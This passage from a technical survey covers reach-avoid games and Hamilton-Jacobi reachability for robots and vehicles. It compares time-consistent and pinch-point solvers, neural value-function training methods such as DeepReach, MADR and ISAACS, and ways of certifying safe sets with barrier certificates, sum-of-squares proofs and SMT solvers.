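Anthony and colleagues compared the two solvers on a single car that had to reach the centre of an area with obstacles. They drew 100 random starting states and ran both solvers from each.

| | Pinch-point | Time-consistent |
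|---|---|---|
| Reached the target safely | 93 | 88 |
| Also stayed safe afterwards | 63 | 78 |
| Iterations, average | 33.94 | 18.6 |
| Iterations, maximum | 140 | 77 |

About a third of the cars that reached the target with the pinch-point plan later entered the failure set. With the time-consistent plan, about a ninth did. The time-consistent solver also needed 45% fewer iterations, probably because each iteration improves several parts of the trajectory instead of one.

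Anthony and colleagues don't explain why five fewer cars reached the target, and the difference may be chance. The two solvers must have had different outcomes from at least five starts. If it was exactly five, the pinch-point method did better in all of them, but five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way once in 16 tries. With more disagreements, the evidence would be weaker. The difference of 15 in later safety is harder to attribute to chance.

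Both solvers stopped as soon as they found a trajectory that reached the target without failing first. When allowed to continue, the time-consistent solver found 84 trajectories that stayed safe, compared with 78. Stopping early also means the theorem may not apply to the strategies found, because it covers only local equilibria and a strategy that has only just become successful need not be one.

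The pinch-point method is also not designed to keep the car safe after arrival, since its objective does not include this. The new solver did better on this measure in the test, but a pinch-point solver with a different objective might also do better. The test did not measure recovery from a deviation, which is the concern of time consistency. Measuring it would require pushing the car off its planned path and checking whether it still succeeds.

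The test has only one car, so there is no equilibrium to find and no other driver to react. The project's public code, dennisant's *Reach Avoid Games*, can run both solvers on the three-agent T-intersection, but its script for large batches of random starts handles only the one-car case. The published examples with two and three agents are individual simulations.

### Planning again instead

A vehicle that replans several times a second might not need a time-consistent plan. Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin's solver can replan this often, typically taking about 0.1 seconds to plan the next 2 seconds when each computation starts from the previous solution.

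Replanning corrects much of the problem for collision avoidance. Once a car has passed the most dangerous point of its old plan, the most dangerous point still ahead becomes the pinch point of the new one. But Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin warn that replanning does not guarantee collision avoidance in general, because the strategies in use at any moment match only the latest game. A short planning horizon is also a risk. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared and plans 2 seconds ahead at constant speed sees a stationary obstacle too late to stop if it is travelling faster than 20 metres per second.

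Replanning helps less once a reach-avoid agent has passed its target. Suppose the five-step trajectory is restarted at $t = 3$, when the agent is 1 metre from the target and will be 3 metres away at $t = 4$. The pinch point of the new game is $t = 3$ itself, because the agent is closest to the target then. No action can change the present state, so the solver again finds nothing to improve. If each new computation starts from the old plan, this can repeat at every restart while the agent drifts towards an obstacle. A different initial guess, such as a sharp turn, might let the solver find an improvement. The time-consistent solver is less likely to get stuck, because it also records the later moments.

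In principle, short plans can be as good as long ones. Hirsch and colleagues prove this for their generalised task, in which an agent can also succeed by being in a suitable state at the deadline. Cutting the game at any time $S$ and using the value function at $S$ as the margin for the final state gives a shorter game with exactly the same value as the original. A plain reach-avoid game has no final margin to hold this information. Shortening the game this way also requires knowing the value function at $S$ for every state the agent might reach by then, a requirement the local methods are meant to avoid.

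A more practical approach is to end every plan in a state from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still off the road. If the next computation fails, the vehicle finishes the old plan. The safety guarantee holds as long as the vehicle can follow that plan closely enough. In *Fast, Smooth, and Safe*, Kumar, Hsu and colleagues (2023) solve reach-avoid problems repeatedly over a moving horizon and obtain a safety guarantee with no time limit. They demonstrated the method on two simulated vehicle models. Fisac worked on both this method and the time-consistent solver.

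### Requiring permanent safety

One could instead use the reach-and-always-avoid objective, which also counts failures after arrival. The pinch point of the five-step trajectory is then the failure margin at $t = 4$, so even a solver that keeps only one moment would try to steer the agent out of the failure set. For a planned trajectory, this is a more direct remedy than time consistency, but Anthony and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

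The exact method of Hirsch and colleagues can also improve the plan before arrival, because it shrinks the target to its safe part. With a wall behind the target, a car using this method would brake on the way in, whereas the time-consistent solver would deal with the wall only after the car had arrived.

A plan can be permanently safe without being time-consistent. If a car has already passed one obstacle with half a metre to spare, later gaps of half a metre cannot worsen its largest failure margin. The car may then pass every other obstacle just as closely, even where it has 3 metres of free space, which a time-consistent plan would use.

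The two requirements also differ in what the agent has to remember. In *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that must cross a traffic cone to reach its target. It should cross if it hasn't visited the target yet and stay away from the cone if it has, so its position alone doesn't determine the right action. They add two numbers to the state, the best target margin and the worst failure margin so far. For a single agent without random disturbances, they prove that a strategy using this information can score as well as any sequence of actions.

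In Anthony and colleagues' definition, by contrast, the restarted game ignores everything before time $s$, so an agent that has already visited its target must visit it again. This is sensible for a car that is meant to park there, but a courier robot that has collected a parcel would keep turning back to the collection point. If the agent should settle at the target, the task can include that requirement. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, called stabilise-avoid.

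These later results don't replace Anthony and colleagues' time-consistent solver for games among agents with different targets, because Sharpless and colleagues' proof covers one agent and Hirsch and colleagues' covers two opposing sides. The solver still applies at the T-intersection, where each of the three agents has its own target, but an agent that follows the solver's plan may reach its target and then crash.

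## Learning value functions for games too large for a grid

A grid with 51 points per axis would need about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ states for a game with 13 variables. A neural network can replace the grid. It is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that estimates the value function at a given joint state and time. A typical network for this purpose has three hidden layers of 512 units each, with about half a million weights, or 2 megabytes.

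Training adjusts the weights until the estimates satisfy a condition that the true value function satisfies. Some methods use the HJI inequality as this condition, while reinforcement learning methods use the recursion that links the value at one moment to the value at the next.

### Fitting the HJI inequality at sampled states

Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced the approach based on the inequality in 2021, in a method called DeepReach. Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, summarise its training rule. If $V_\theta$ is the network's estimate with weights $\theta$, the residual is the left-hand side of the HJI inequality:

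$$R_\theta(x,t) = \max\Big\{\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + H(x,\nabla V_\theta),\ l - V_\theta\Big\},\ g - V_\theta\Big\}.$$

For the true value function, the residual is zero wherever the gradient exists. Training therefore minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,t)^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\theta(x,T) - \max\{l,g\})^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over randomly drawn states and times, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the condition at the deadline. At each step, the program draws a batch of states and times, differentiates the network's formula to get the gradient, computes $L$, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody has to supply correct values of $V$. Training usually begins with times close to the deadline and gradually adds earlier ones, much as a grid calculation works backward.

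A small residual doesn't prove that the network is accurate. The earlier example of a cart with no target had a false solution that satisfied the inequality everywhere except at a kink at $x = 0$. Rounding off the kink within a centimetre on either side gives a smooth function that a network could represent, and that function still shows the cart winning a game it always loses. On a 6-metre rail, only about one random sample in 300 would land in the rounded strip and reveal the error.

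The choice of training states also affects accuracy. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) concentrate them on trajectories that only just avoid failure. These trajectories touch the edge of the failure set while moving parallel to it, so the method finds points where this is possible and traces the trajectories backward in time. For a simulated racing car, this cut the failure rate of a small, briefly trained network from 66% to 30%. Longer training brought the failure rate down to 8% and reduced the method's advantage.

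### Replacing the sum in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program improves a strategy by trying out actions, usually in a simulator. The standard methods maximise a sum of rewards, which has the same problem as scoring a trajectory by its average cost. A worst-moment update avoids the sum. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use this one for a reach-avoid game with a deadline:

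$$V(x,t) \leftarrow \max\Big\{ g(x),\ \min\big\{ l(x),\ \min_a \max_b V(x',t+1) \big\}\Big\}.$$

Here $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ when the agent chooses $a$ and the opponent chooses $b$. The program computes the right-hand side with the current network, then moves the network's output at $x$ towards the result. It needs only a simulator that returns the next state, not the gradient of $V$ or the equations of motion.

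Kai-Chieh Hsu and colleagues brought reach-avoid tasks into reinforcement learning in 2021 with a discounted version of such an update. Discounting gives later events less weight, which keeps errors in the network's initial values from persisting when the game has no deadline. Suppose an agent only has to avoid failure, so the undiscounted update is $V(x) \leftarrow \max\{g(x), \min_a \max_b V(x')\}$. If the network starts with $V = 100$ everywhere and $g$ never exceeds 100, the update returns 100 everywhere, and the error never disappears.

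### How discounting can change the winner

One way to discount is to mix the future with the present margins, using a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\max\{l,g\} + \gamma \max\big\{g,\ \min\{l,\ \min_a \max_b V(x')\}\big\}.$$

Each update now multiplies any error in $V$ by at most $\gamma$, so repeated updates approach a single solution. But this solution may have the wrong sign. For example, a cart can move one position per step towards position 0, with no obstacle or opponent. The target is every position up to 1, and $l = x - 1$. The cart can win from every position. The table gives the values of $V$ in this example for $\gamma = 0.9$, and for an alternative that discounts the target margin itself.

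| Starting position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mixing in present margins | −1 | −0.90 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Discounting the margin | −1 | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.73 | −0.66 | −0.59 | −0.53 |

Mixing in the present margins wrongly classifies every position from 5 onward as lost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error begins at position 14.

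The same distortion is dangerous for an agent that only has to avoid failure. Suppose a boat has no engine, and a current carries it one position per step towards a waterfall at position 0, with $g = 1 - x$. Without the target terms, the formula gives the numbers in the second row with their signs reversed. At position 5 the value is −0.31, which marks the boat as safe although it can't escape.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, work out the theory of the alternative in the last row, which builds on a value function that Choi and colleagues introduced in 2021. It multiplies the target margin $s$ seconds from now by $e^{-\lambda s}$:

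$$V(x) = \min_{a(\cdot)}\ \min_{s \ge 0}\ e^{-\lambda s}\, l(x_s).$$

The factor is always positive, so it never changes the sign of a margin. El-Hajj and colleagues proved that the corresponding update has exactly one solution, and that this solution gives the correct winning set. The update also rewards early arrival, so an agent no longer gets the same score if it delays driving.

The drawback is that victories many steps away have values very close to zero. If the cart needs 50 steps to reach position 0, its value is −0.005. States from which the agent can never reach the target have a value of exactly 0, so a network with an error of 0.01 can't reliably distinguish the two. El-Hajj and colleagues tested the update on one problem with two state variables and another with three, and the results agreed closely with numerical solutions. Their theory covers a single agent that either reaches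 a target or avoids failure. They leave reach-avoid tasks and disturbances for later work, along with a proof that training a network converges.

### Training against an adversary

To handle an opponent, the program also has to find the opponent's action that is worst for the controller. ISAACS (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains one network to choose the controller's action and another to choose the opponent's, which is modeled as a disturbance meant to drive the system into failure. A third network, the critic, is trained alongside them to estimate the value of their actions. Once trained, the controller can react quickly because it no longer has to search for an action.

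Training is difficult because each network learns from the others while they are still changing, which Feng and colleagues call a moving-target problem. When the controller improves, the adversary's training becomes out of date, and an error in the critic disrupts the training of both. The result also depends on the adversary's skill. If the adversary never finds the most damaging gust of wind, the controller never learns to resist it, and the critic may mark a dangerous state as safe.

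### Simulated play for both sides

Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025), in *MADR*, return to the HJI inequality and add examples from simulated play. Their method trains one value network and no separate networks for the players. It produces examples for the agent's side as follows:

1. Draw a random state and time.
2. Simulate 100 random action sequences for the agent. At every moment, the opponent takes the action that is worst for the agent according to the gradient of the current network.
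3. Keep the best sequence, generate new ones around it, and repeat this ten times.
4. Record the best score as an estimate of the value at the starting state. If the simulation stops before the deadline, the network's own estimate stands in for the rest of the game.

The method then swaps the roles to produce a second set of examples, searching for the opponent's best sequence while the agent follows the network. Training minimises the HJI residual plus the difference between the network's estimates and the recorded scores.

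Each set of examples makes up for a weakness of the other. If the network gives the opponent a poor strategy, the agent's simulated scores are too good, but the search on the opponent's side can find the stronger attack. If the search were perfect and always ran to the deadline, the true value would lie between the two scores. But it tries a limited number of sequences and often relies on the network for the end of the game, so the scores are not strict bounds.

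Teoh and colleagues first tested MADR on a simulated drone with 13 state variables that flies towards a pillar in the worst wind the model allows. Across 100,000 runs, the drone stayed safe in 98.9% with MADR and 86.6% with ISAACS. MADR's estimates also rarely overstated how safe the drone was. MADR took 4.2 hours to train, compared with 1.7 hours for plain DeepReach.

A pursuit game with six variables allowed a comparison with a grid solution. Two identical vehicles move at 0.5 metres per second with a limited turning rate, and the pursuer wins by coming within 0.36 metres of the evader. The table's last column shows how often the grid-based pursuer caught each evader from 100 starting states that the grid solution classifies as safe but near the edge of the safe set.

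| Evader's method | States marked unsafe | Overlap of safe sets | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7.51% | 1 | 10% |
| MADR | 7.82% | 0.997 | 17% |
| DeepReach | 4.60% | 0.969 | 71% |
| ISAACS | 0.37% | 0.928 | 60% |

The overlaps that Teoh and colleagues published all fit the safe sets. They present them as a comparison of unsafe sets, but two sets that fill 7.51% and 7.82% of the space can overlap by at most 0.96. Over 92% of the states are safe, so the overlap is high for every method. ISAACS scores 0.928 even though it found at most a twentieth of the unsafe set.

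The capture rates are more informative. A perfect evader would never be caught from these states, so even the grid-based evader's 10% capture rate reflects numerical error. MADR comes much closer to that rate than the other two methods do, and the difference of seven captures in 100 between MADR and the grid-based evader could be partly chance.

A game between two drones, with 20 variables in total, had no exact solution. The evader had to stay out of the region of strong downwash below the pursuer. MADR's evader was caught in at most 7% of one-second runs, whichever method controlled the pursuer. As a pursuer, MADR had no clear advantage over a controller that searches for good actions during the game. The two methods caught that controller's evader in 21% and 29% of runs.

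### Tests on robots

When the two sides are evenly matched, the evader is safe from most states, so the value function gives the pursuer little basis for choosing between actions. Teoh and colleagues trained a second value function that rewards the pursuer for minimizing its largest distance from the evader during the game. In their combined method, MADR-FOLLOW, the pursuer follows this second function until the original one shows a useful way to attack.

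Two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots, played the six-variable game for up to 500 seconds from six starting positions. The networks had been trained on games of only 3 seconds. The grid-based pursuer took an average of 31 seconds to capture the grid-based evader, while MADR-FOLLOW took 37 and DeepReach took 355. MADR did less well as an evader, lasting an average of 15 seconds against the grid-based pursuer, about half as long as the grid-based evader.

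In three-minute flights with two small Crazyflie drones, the pursuer kept the evader in the capture region 26.4% of the time with MADR-FOLLOW and 11.6% with plain MADR. A workstation ran the networks and sent commands 50 times a second, and a motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions. The networks ran fast enough to control these drones, but the flights don't show that the drones could manage without outside sensors and computers.

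In the last test, a drone faced a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that a person steered remotely. In one role the drone followed the humanoid and lunged at it. In the other it side-stepped the humanoid, which still sometimes hit it with a knee. Teoh and colleagues modelled the humanoid as if it could move like a drone, which overstates its agility. They describe six example runs and give no success rate.

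MADR solves avoid-only games, in which one side tries to stay out of the failure set and the other tries to force it in. Neither side has to reach a target while avoiding failures of its own.

### Why a target makes training harder

Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues (2026) study a spacecraft that must dock with a satellite without hitting it in *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*. They give two reasons why training fails more easily when there is both a target and a failure set. First, the nested minimum and maximum in the HJI inequality make the training signal very weak over most of the state space. Second, the winning set keeps growing as the deadline moves further away, whereas the set of states from which failure is unavoidable usually stops growing early, so an error near the deadline has more time to spread.

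Docking is also geometrically difficult because the target lies right beside the obstacle. The spacecraft must come within 10 centimetres of the port's axis, with a sideways speed below 2 centimetres per second and an approach speed between 3 and 10 centimetres per second.

Thorup and colleagues add scores from simulated trajectories to the training, much as MADR does, and concentrate the samples near the target. They pause at regular checkpoints to compare the network with new simulated scores, and move on to earlier times only when the error is small enough. At each checkpoint, they also generate new training scores by improving trajectories from the current network, so these scores get better as the network's estimates do.

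In a planar version with six variables, the method correctly classified 81% of the winning states, as determined by a grid solution, and misclassified 0.15% of the losing states as winning. DeepReach correctly classified only 11% of the winning states. The reinforcement learning method from 2021 correctly classified 96% of them, but also misclassified 59% of the losing states as winning. Even an error rate of 0.15% can matter if winning states are rare. If they made up 1% of the sample, about 15% of the states the network classified as winning would be losing.

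The full problem has 13 variables, and training took 28 hours. The spacecraft docked in 98.88% of 10,000 simulated attempts, hit the satellite in 0.58% and ran out of time in the rest. In a comparison with 500 starts, the spacecraft docked in 99.2% of attempts with the new method and in none with DeepReach or reinforcement learning.

These rates measure the controller more than the accuracy of the winning set. The network was trained on 10-second games, but docking took 32 seconds on average, so most attempts began outside the set it had learned. The controller followed the value function's gradient until the state entered that set, and a separately trained network could override the controller to prevent a collision. There was no disturbance or opponent, and the satellite didn't tumble.

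### Choosing actions without a gradient

DeepReach uses networks made of sine functions because their derivatives are smooth, but such networks can develop ripples where the true value function has a sharp edge. Feng and colleagues avoid using the gradient by comparing next states. For each part of an action, such as steering or acceleration, their method tries the largest and smallest permitted values and looks up the network's estimate for each resulting state. A strategy network is then trained to copy the better option for that side. Two values are enough for most vehicles because, as with the grid tables, the best action is nearly always at one of its limits.

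The method divides the game into short periods and trains separate networks for each, working backwards from the deadline. Once trained, a period's networks stay fixed and provide the final values for the period before it. In the main test, two cars drive towards each other on a road partly blocked by a stranded vehicle, and one has to yield early in the 8-second game. The method succeeded in 99.71% of runs, compared with 9% for a single network covering the whole game.

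On the same ten-variable problem, reinforcement learning succeeded in 3.5% of runs and a version of DeepReach with simulated examples in 2.5%. The new method's developers ran these comparisons and report tuning the older programs carefully, but they did not include MADR. A statistical check also certified the new network's winning set for the cars' usual starting states.

The method is sensitive to the length of the time step. Halving the step from 0.05 to 0.025 seconds reduced its success rate to 82%. Smaller steps generally improve accuracy on a grid, but here they bring the two next states closer together, so a small error in the network can reverse the comparison. They also give errors more steps over which to build up. Very long steps failed too, and steps between 0.125 and 0.15 seconds worked best.

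Feng and colleagues also solved a problem with 80 variables, but it had no opponent, and its structure was simple enough to allow an exact solution. Their ten-variable pursuit game is a better test. Two pursuers must catch an evader without hitting an obstacle or each other, so they have both a target set and a failure set. The table shows how often the pursuers succeeded in 50 runs, compared with a controller that samples possible trajectories during the game.

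| | Evader samples trajectories | Evader uses the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Pursuers sample trajectories** | 36% | 0% |
| **Pursuers use the network** | 88% | 42% |

The network was better in both roles. But without an exact solution, nobody can tell how many of the evader's escapes began in states from which the pursuers should have won.

### Games without a formula for the best action

DeepReach needs the Hamiltonian at every sampled state, and for many vehicles a formula gives the best actions needed to compute it. There may be no such formula if, for example, a vehicle slows down as it turns more sharply, so Li and colleagues find the actions numerically at each sample. Normally, the training program would then have to compute how every change in the weights affects these actions, which is slow and uses a lot of memory.

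A proof shows that the actions can be treated as constants when differentiating the Hamiltonian. When both sides play their best responses, a small change in either action has no first-order effect on the Hamiltonian, unless a limit on the action already rules that change out. The result requires that neither side gains by reacting to the other and that only one pair of best actions exists.

In a two-variable pursuit game, the size of the computed losing set differed from that of a grid solution by 0.11%. Larger versions combined several independent pairs of players, and the evaders lost if any one evader lost. Li and colleagues checked these larger games by simulating play with both sides using the network's strategies. The evaders survived from 99.1% of the states that the network classified as safe in the 10-variable game, and from 96.4% in the 50-variable game.

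They also tried a reach-avoid game with six variables, in which a drone must reach a target in hostile wind without hitting the ground or tilting too far. The network marked 922 of 2,048 random starting states as winning. The drone reached the target from 837 of these, crashed from 71 and ran out of time from 14. Leaving out states with a value within 0.05 of zero reduced the error rate from 9% to 4%. The simulated wind followed the network's estimate of the worst case, so a better opponent might have caused more failures.

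### Agents with separate goals

In Feng and colleagues' narrow-passage problem, two cars have different destinations, but one controller drives both. The target margin is $\max\{l^1, l^2\}$, so both cars must be at their destinations at the same moment. The whole task fails if either car collides or leaves the road. This turns a general-sum game into a single-agent problem. A solution shows that both cars can succeed if they cooperate, but not that either driver would want to keep to the plan.

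The worst-moment update can also give each agent its own value:

$$V^i(x) \leftarrow \max\big\{ g^i(x),\ \min\{ l^i(x),\ V^i(x') \}\big\}.$$

Now $x'$ depends on every agent's current strategy, and each agent changes its own strategy to lower its own $V^i$. The moving-target problem worsens because each agent's learning changes the game for the others. In the crossing game, two cars that learn at the same time can keep switching between going and waiting, as they do when both revise their plans at once. Even when learning settles, cars from separate training runs may have learned different crossing orders, just as separate solvers can find different equilibria.

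Safe reinforcement learning often instead maximises a sum of rewards while limiting the expected sum of costs. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per trip, an agent can crash on one trip in a hundred and still satisfy the constraint. A worst-moment objective rules this out, but it needs an assumption about the other agents. Each agent can be trained against a single adversary that controls all the others, much as ISAACS trains against an adversary that controls disturbances. The agents then don't need to agree on an order, but they act with the caution usual in worst-case methods.

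## Turning an approximate solution into a guarantee

Grids, neural networks and simplified games give approximate winning sets, and the direction of the error matters as well as its size. If the computed set omits states from which the agent could win, the agent has fewer options. If the set includes states from which the agent loses, a robot that relies on it may crash.

An inner approximation lies entirely inside the true winning set, and an outer approximation contains all of it. An estimate $\hat V$ that differs from the true value $V$ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere gives both:

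$$\{\hat V \le -\varepsilon\} \ \subseteq\ \{V \le 0\} \ \subseteq\ \{\hat V \le \varepsilon\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an estimate of −0.3 proves that the agent wins, an estimate of 0.3 proves that the opponent wins, and an estimate of 0.1 leaves the question open. If the agent only wants to avoid unsafe errors, it is enough that the estimate is never below the true value.

### Barrier certificates

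A guarantee of safety doesn't require the value function. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the joint state that is positive throughout the failure set and that the agent can always keep from rising above 0. The condition to check is that, wherever $B = 0$,

$$\min_a \max_b\ \nabla B \cdot f(x,a,b) \le 0.$$

An agent that starts with $B \le 0$ can then stay out of the failure set forever. The idea goes back to a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in 1942.

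Suppose a car at speed $v$ can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and a pedestrian at distance $d$ ahead may walk towards it at up to 1 metre per second. A suitable certificate is

$$B = \frac{v^2}{10} + \frac{v}{5} - d.$$

Under full braking, the first two terms of $B$ fall at a rate of $v + 1$ and the distance $d$ shrinks at a rate of at most $v + 1$, so $B$ never rises. At 10 metres per second, the car is safe if the pedestrian is at least 12 metres away, compared with 10 metres for a pedestrian who stands still. The guarantee holds however the pedestrian walks within their speed limit, but only until the car stops, because the pedestrian can still walk into a stationary car.

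The condition works for any differential equation and has no built-in limit on the number of variables. There are also versions for systems that switch abruptly between modes. Finding $B$ is hard, and for large systems so is checking the condition at every state on the edge. A barrier certificate doesn't prove that the agent ever reaches its target, since a parked car can satisfy the condition forever.

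### Sums of squares

Landry, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Reach-Avoid Problems via Sum-of-Squares Optimization and Dynamic Programming*, use a similar condition to prove arrival as well. They describe a set of states for each moment by a polynomial inequality and require four things:

1. At the deadline, the set is the target.
2. At the edge of the set, outside the target, the agent's control keeps the state inside the set as the set changes, whatever the opponent does.
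3. The set contains no failure states outside the target.
4. The control stays within its limits.

A state that stays inside the set until the deadline must end up in the target, so these conditions make the set an inner approximation of the winning set.

Each of the last three conditions says that some polynomial is never negative on a certain region. Testing this directly is intractable in general, but a polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative, and a computer can search for such a sum efficiently. For example, to prove that $2 - x$ is positive wherever $x^2 - 1 \le 0$, it is enough to find

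$$2 - x + \tfrac12(x^2 - 1) = \tfrac12 (x-1)^2 + 1.$$

The right-hand side is positive everywhere. Between −1 and 1, the term $\tfrac12(x^2-1)$ is at most 0, so $2 - x$ must be positive there. The computer has to find the multiplier, which is $\tfrac12$ here.

The method needs polynomial dynamics, so a modeller has to replace or rewrite the sines and cosines in a car's equations. It assumes only that the opponent's actions are limited. In the largest example, which has two cars and six variables, one car reaches its target region without a collision even if the other drifts into its lane. Landry and colleagues believed this was the first six-variable reach-avoid set computed with a general numerical method.

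The search may miss winning states, because a polynomial can be non-negative without being a sum of squares. This makes the set smaller but not unsafe. More seriously, the program checks the conditions only at separate moments and replaces rates of change with differences between those moments. A strict proof would also have to bound the error from these time steps.

### Linear models with an error envelope

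For games with linear dynamics, the Hopf formula gives the value at a single state without a grid. In the simplest case, the velocity depends only on the players' actions, and the score is a convex target margin $l$ at the deadline. With time $\tau$ left,

$$V(x,\tau) = \max_p\ \{\, p\cdot x - l^*(p) + \tau H(p) \,\}, \qquad l^*(p) = \max_y\ \{\, p \cdot y - l(y) \,\}.$$

Suppose an agent can drive a cart at up to 2 metres per second, an opponent can push it at up to 1 metre per second, and the target is the interval from −1 to 1. Then $l = |x| - 1$ and $H = -|p|$, while $l^*$ equals 1 for $p$ between −1 and 1 and is infinite otherwise. If the cart is at $x = 4$ with 3.5 seconds left, the maximum is at $p = 1$ and the value is $4 - 1 - 3.5 = -0.5$, so the agent can finish half a metre inside the target.

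The search for $p$ has only as many unknowns as the state has variables, and researchers have used the formula on linear systems with up to 4,096 variables. But the search has to find the true maximum, because any other $p$ gives a value that is too low, which makes the agent's position look better than it is.

*Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) extends the method to nonlinear games by treating the error of a linear model as an extra opponent. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with heading $\theta$ moves sideways at $10 \sin\theta$, which a linear model replaces with $10\,\theta$. If the heading stays within 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, the two differ by at most 0.045 metres per second. An agent that can win in the linear model despite an extra push of up to that size can also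 win the real game. If the heading may reach 1 radian, the model must allow a push of up to 1.6 metres per second, which the agent may be unable to overcome.

The model error must therefore be bounded over every state the players could reach. Sharpless and colleagues get this region from another method, which encloses all possible trajectories regardless of the players' goals. The players' actions must affect the velocity linearly, but the state may affect it nonlinearly. The largest example is a pursuit game among five cars with 15 variables. Their method handles games in which the agent either reaches a set or avoids one, but not yet tasks that combine a target with a failure set.

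### Training a network to err on the safe side

A neural value function comes with no such bound, and ordinary training penalises optimistic and cautious errors equally. According to *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), a network that fits the equation everywhere except at kinks errs there in the optimistic, unsafe direction, like the false solution for the cart without a target.

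In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) train networks for avoid-only games to err towards caution. Their formula for the network's output adds a positive amount to the current failure margin, so the estimate cannot fall below that margin. Training then aims to satisfy the HJI inequality with $\varepsilon$ to spare on the cautious side. They prove that the exact solution of this stricter problem lies between $V$ and $V + \varepsilon\tau$, where $\tau$ is the time left. The same $\varepsilon$ covers errors in the dynamics that change the Hamiltonian by at most $\varepsilon$.

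No network reaches the exact solution, so the theorem doesn't certify the trained network. In a pursuit game with six variables and a known solution, the new network missed 0.06% of the unsafe states, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach and 2.0% for MADR. The new network wrongly marked 0.65% of the safe states as unsafe, about twice as many as DeepReach. Shifting DeepReach's threshold until it missed as few unsafe states as the new network gave it an unsafe set of almost the same size. But choosing that threshold requires the true solution, which nobody has for larger games.

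### Checking a network at every state

To rule out errors that random samples miss, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that can prove statements about all states in a region at once. It looks for a state where the network's error at the deadline exceeds $\varepsilon_1$, or a state and time where the residual of the differential equation exceeds $\varepsilon_2$. If it proves that there are none, the network's value is within

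$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t)$$

of the true value everywhere, which gives both an inner and an outer approximation. If it finds a counterexample, training continues with extra samples nearby.

The published example uses a cart described by its position and speed, and a network with one hidden layer of 16 units. The solver took 23 minutes to certify an error bound of 0.30. It refuted a bound of 0.27 within 22 seconds, but certified it in 46 minutes after the network was trained further. Certifying 0.243 took another 92 minutes, and the next attempt failed. The margin in this problem never goes below −0.5, so even the best certified error is about half of the largest possible margin of success. The theory allows for an opponent, but this example has none. Solanki and colleagues note that the solver limits network size in practice, and the networks for games with 13 variables have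 about a hundred times as many units as the cart's.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) combines a quick search for counterexamples with occasional runs of a mixed-integer program, which can prove that none remain. The method first learns models of the controlled system and of its safety margin from data. The proof applies to those learned models, so a guarantee for the real system also needs a bound on their errors.

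### Certifying a learned plan

Certifying what a learned controller does from one region is often easier than certifying a whole value function. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) takes the easier approach for reach-avoid tasks with a bounded disturbance. Its training method discounts the target and failure margins themselves, which leaves their signs unchanged, as in El-Hajj and colleagues' method. With enough discounting, the value function is also Lipschitz continuous, meaning its slope has a fixed upper limit. Without discounting, the value can jump between a state from which the agent barely wins and a neighbouring state from which it never reaches the target, and a network has trouble representing such a jump.

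The certificate itself doesn't rely on the network's values. The program simulates the learned controller without any disturbance and records its actions. It then bounds how far a disturbance could push the state away from this trajectory. Suppose the start is uncertain by $\varepsilon_x$, the disturbance is at most $\varepsilon_d$, and one step can multiply these by at most $L_x$ and $L_d$. After $t$ steps, the deviation is at most

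$$\Delta_t = L_x^t\,\varepsilon_x + \big(1 + L_x + \dots + L_x^{t-1}\big)\, L_d\,\varepsilon_d.$$

If every state within this distance is in the target at some step, and outside the failure set up to then, the whole region around the starting state is winning. A second certificate uses convex optimisation to search for the worst deviation, which gives a tighter bound but takes longer. Both can run about ten times a second.

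The bound grows quickly. With $L_x = 1.05$, $\varepsilon_x = 0.1$ and a disturbance that adds 0.01 per step, the bound on the deviation is 0.42 after 15 steps and 1.10 after 30. One reason is that the certificate replays the recorded actions without feedback, so it would fail in the windy lane, which requires feedback.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a drone that has to overtake another at a gate, a problem with 12 variables. In simulations with random disturbances, the drone succeeded from 88.9% of the starting states in the learned winning set and from all those in the certified set. Real drones also succeeded from 50 certified starts, excluding flights with weak batteries or failed position sensors. The rival drone flew straight to the gate, and its acceleration could differ from the expected value by at most 0.1 metres per second squared. The certificate covers every deviation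 up to that size, but not a rival that tries to block the way.

### Testing by simulation

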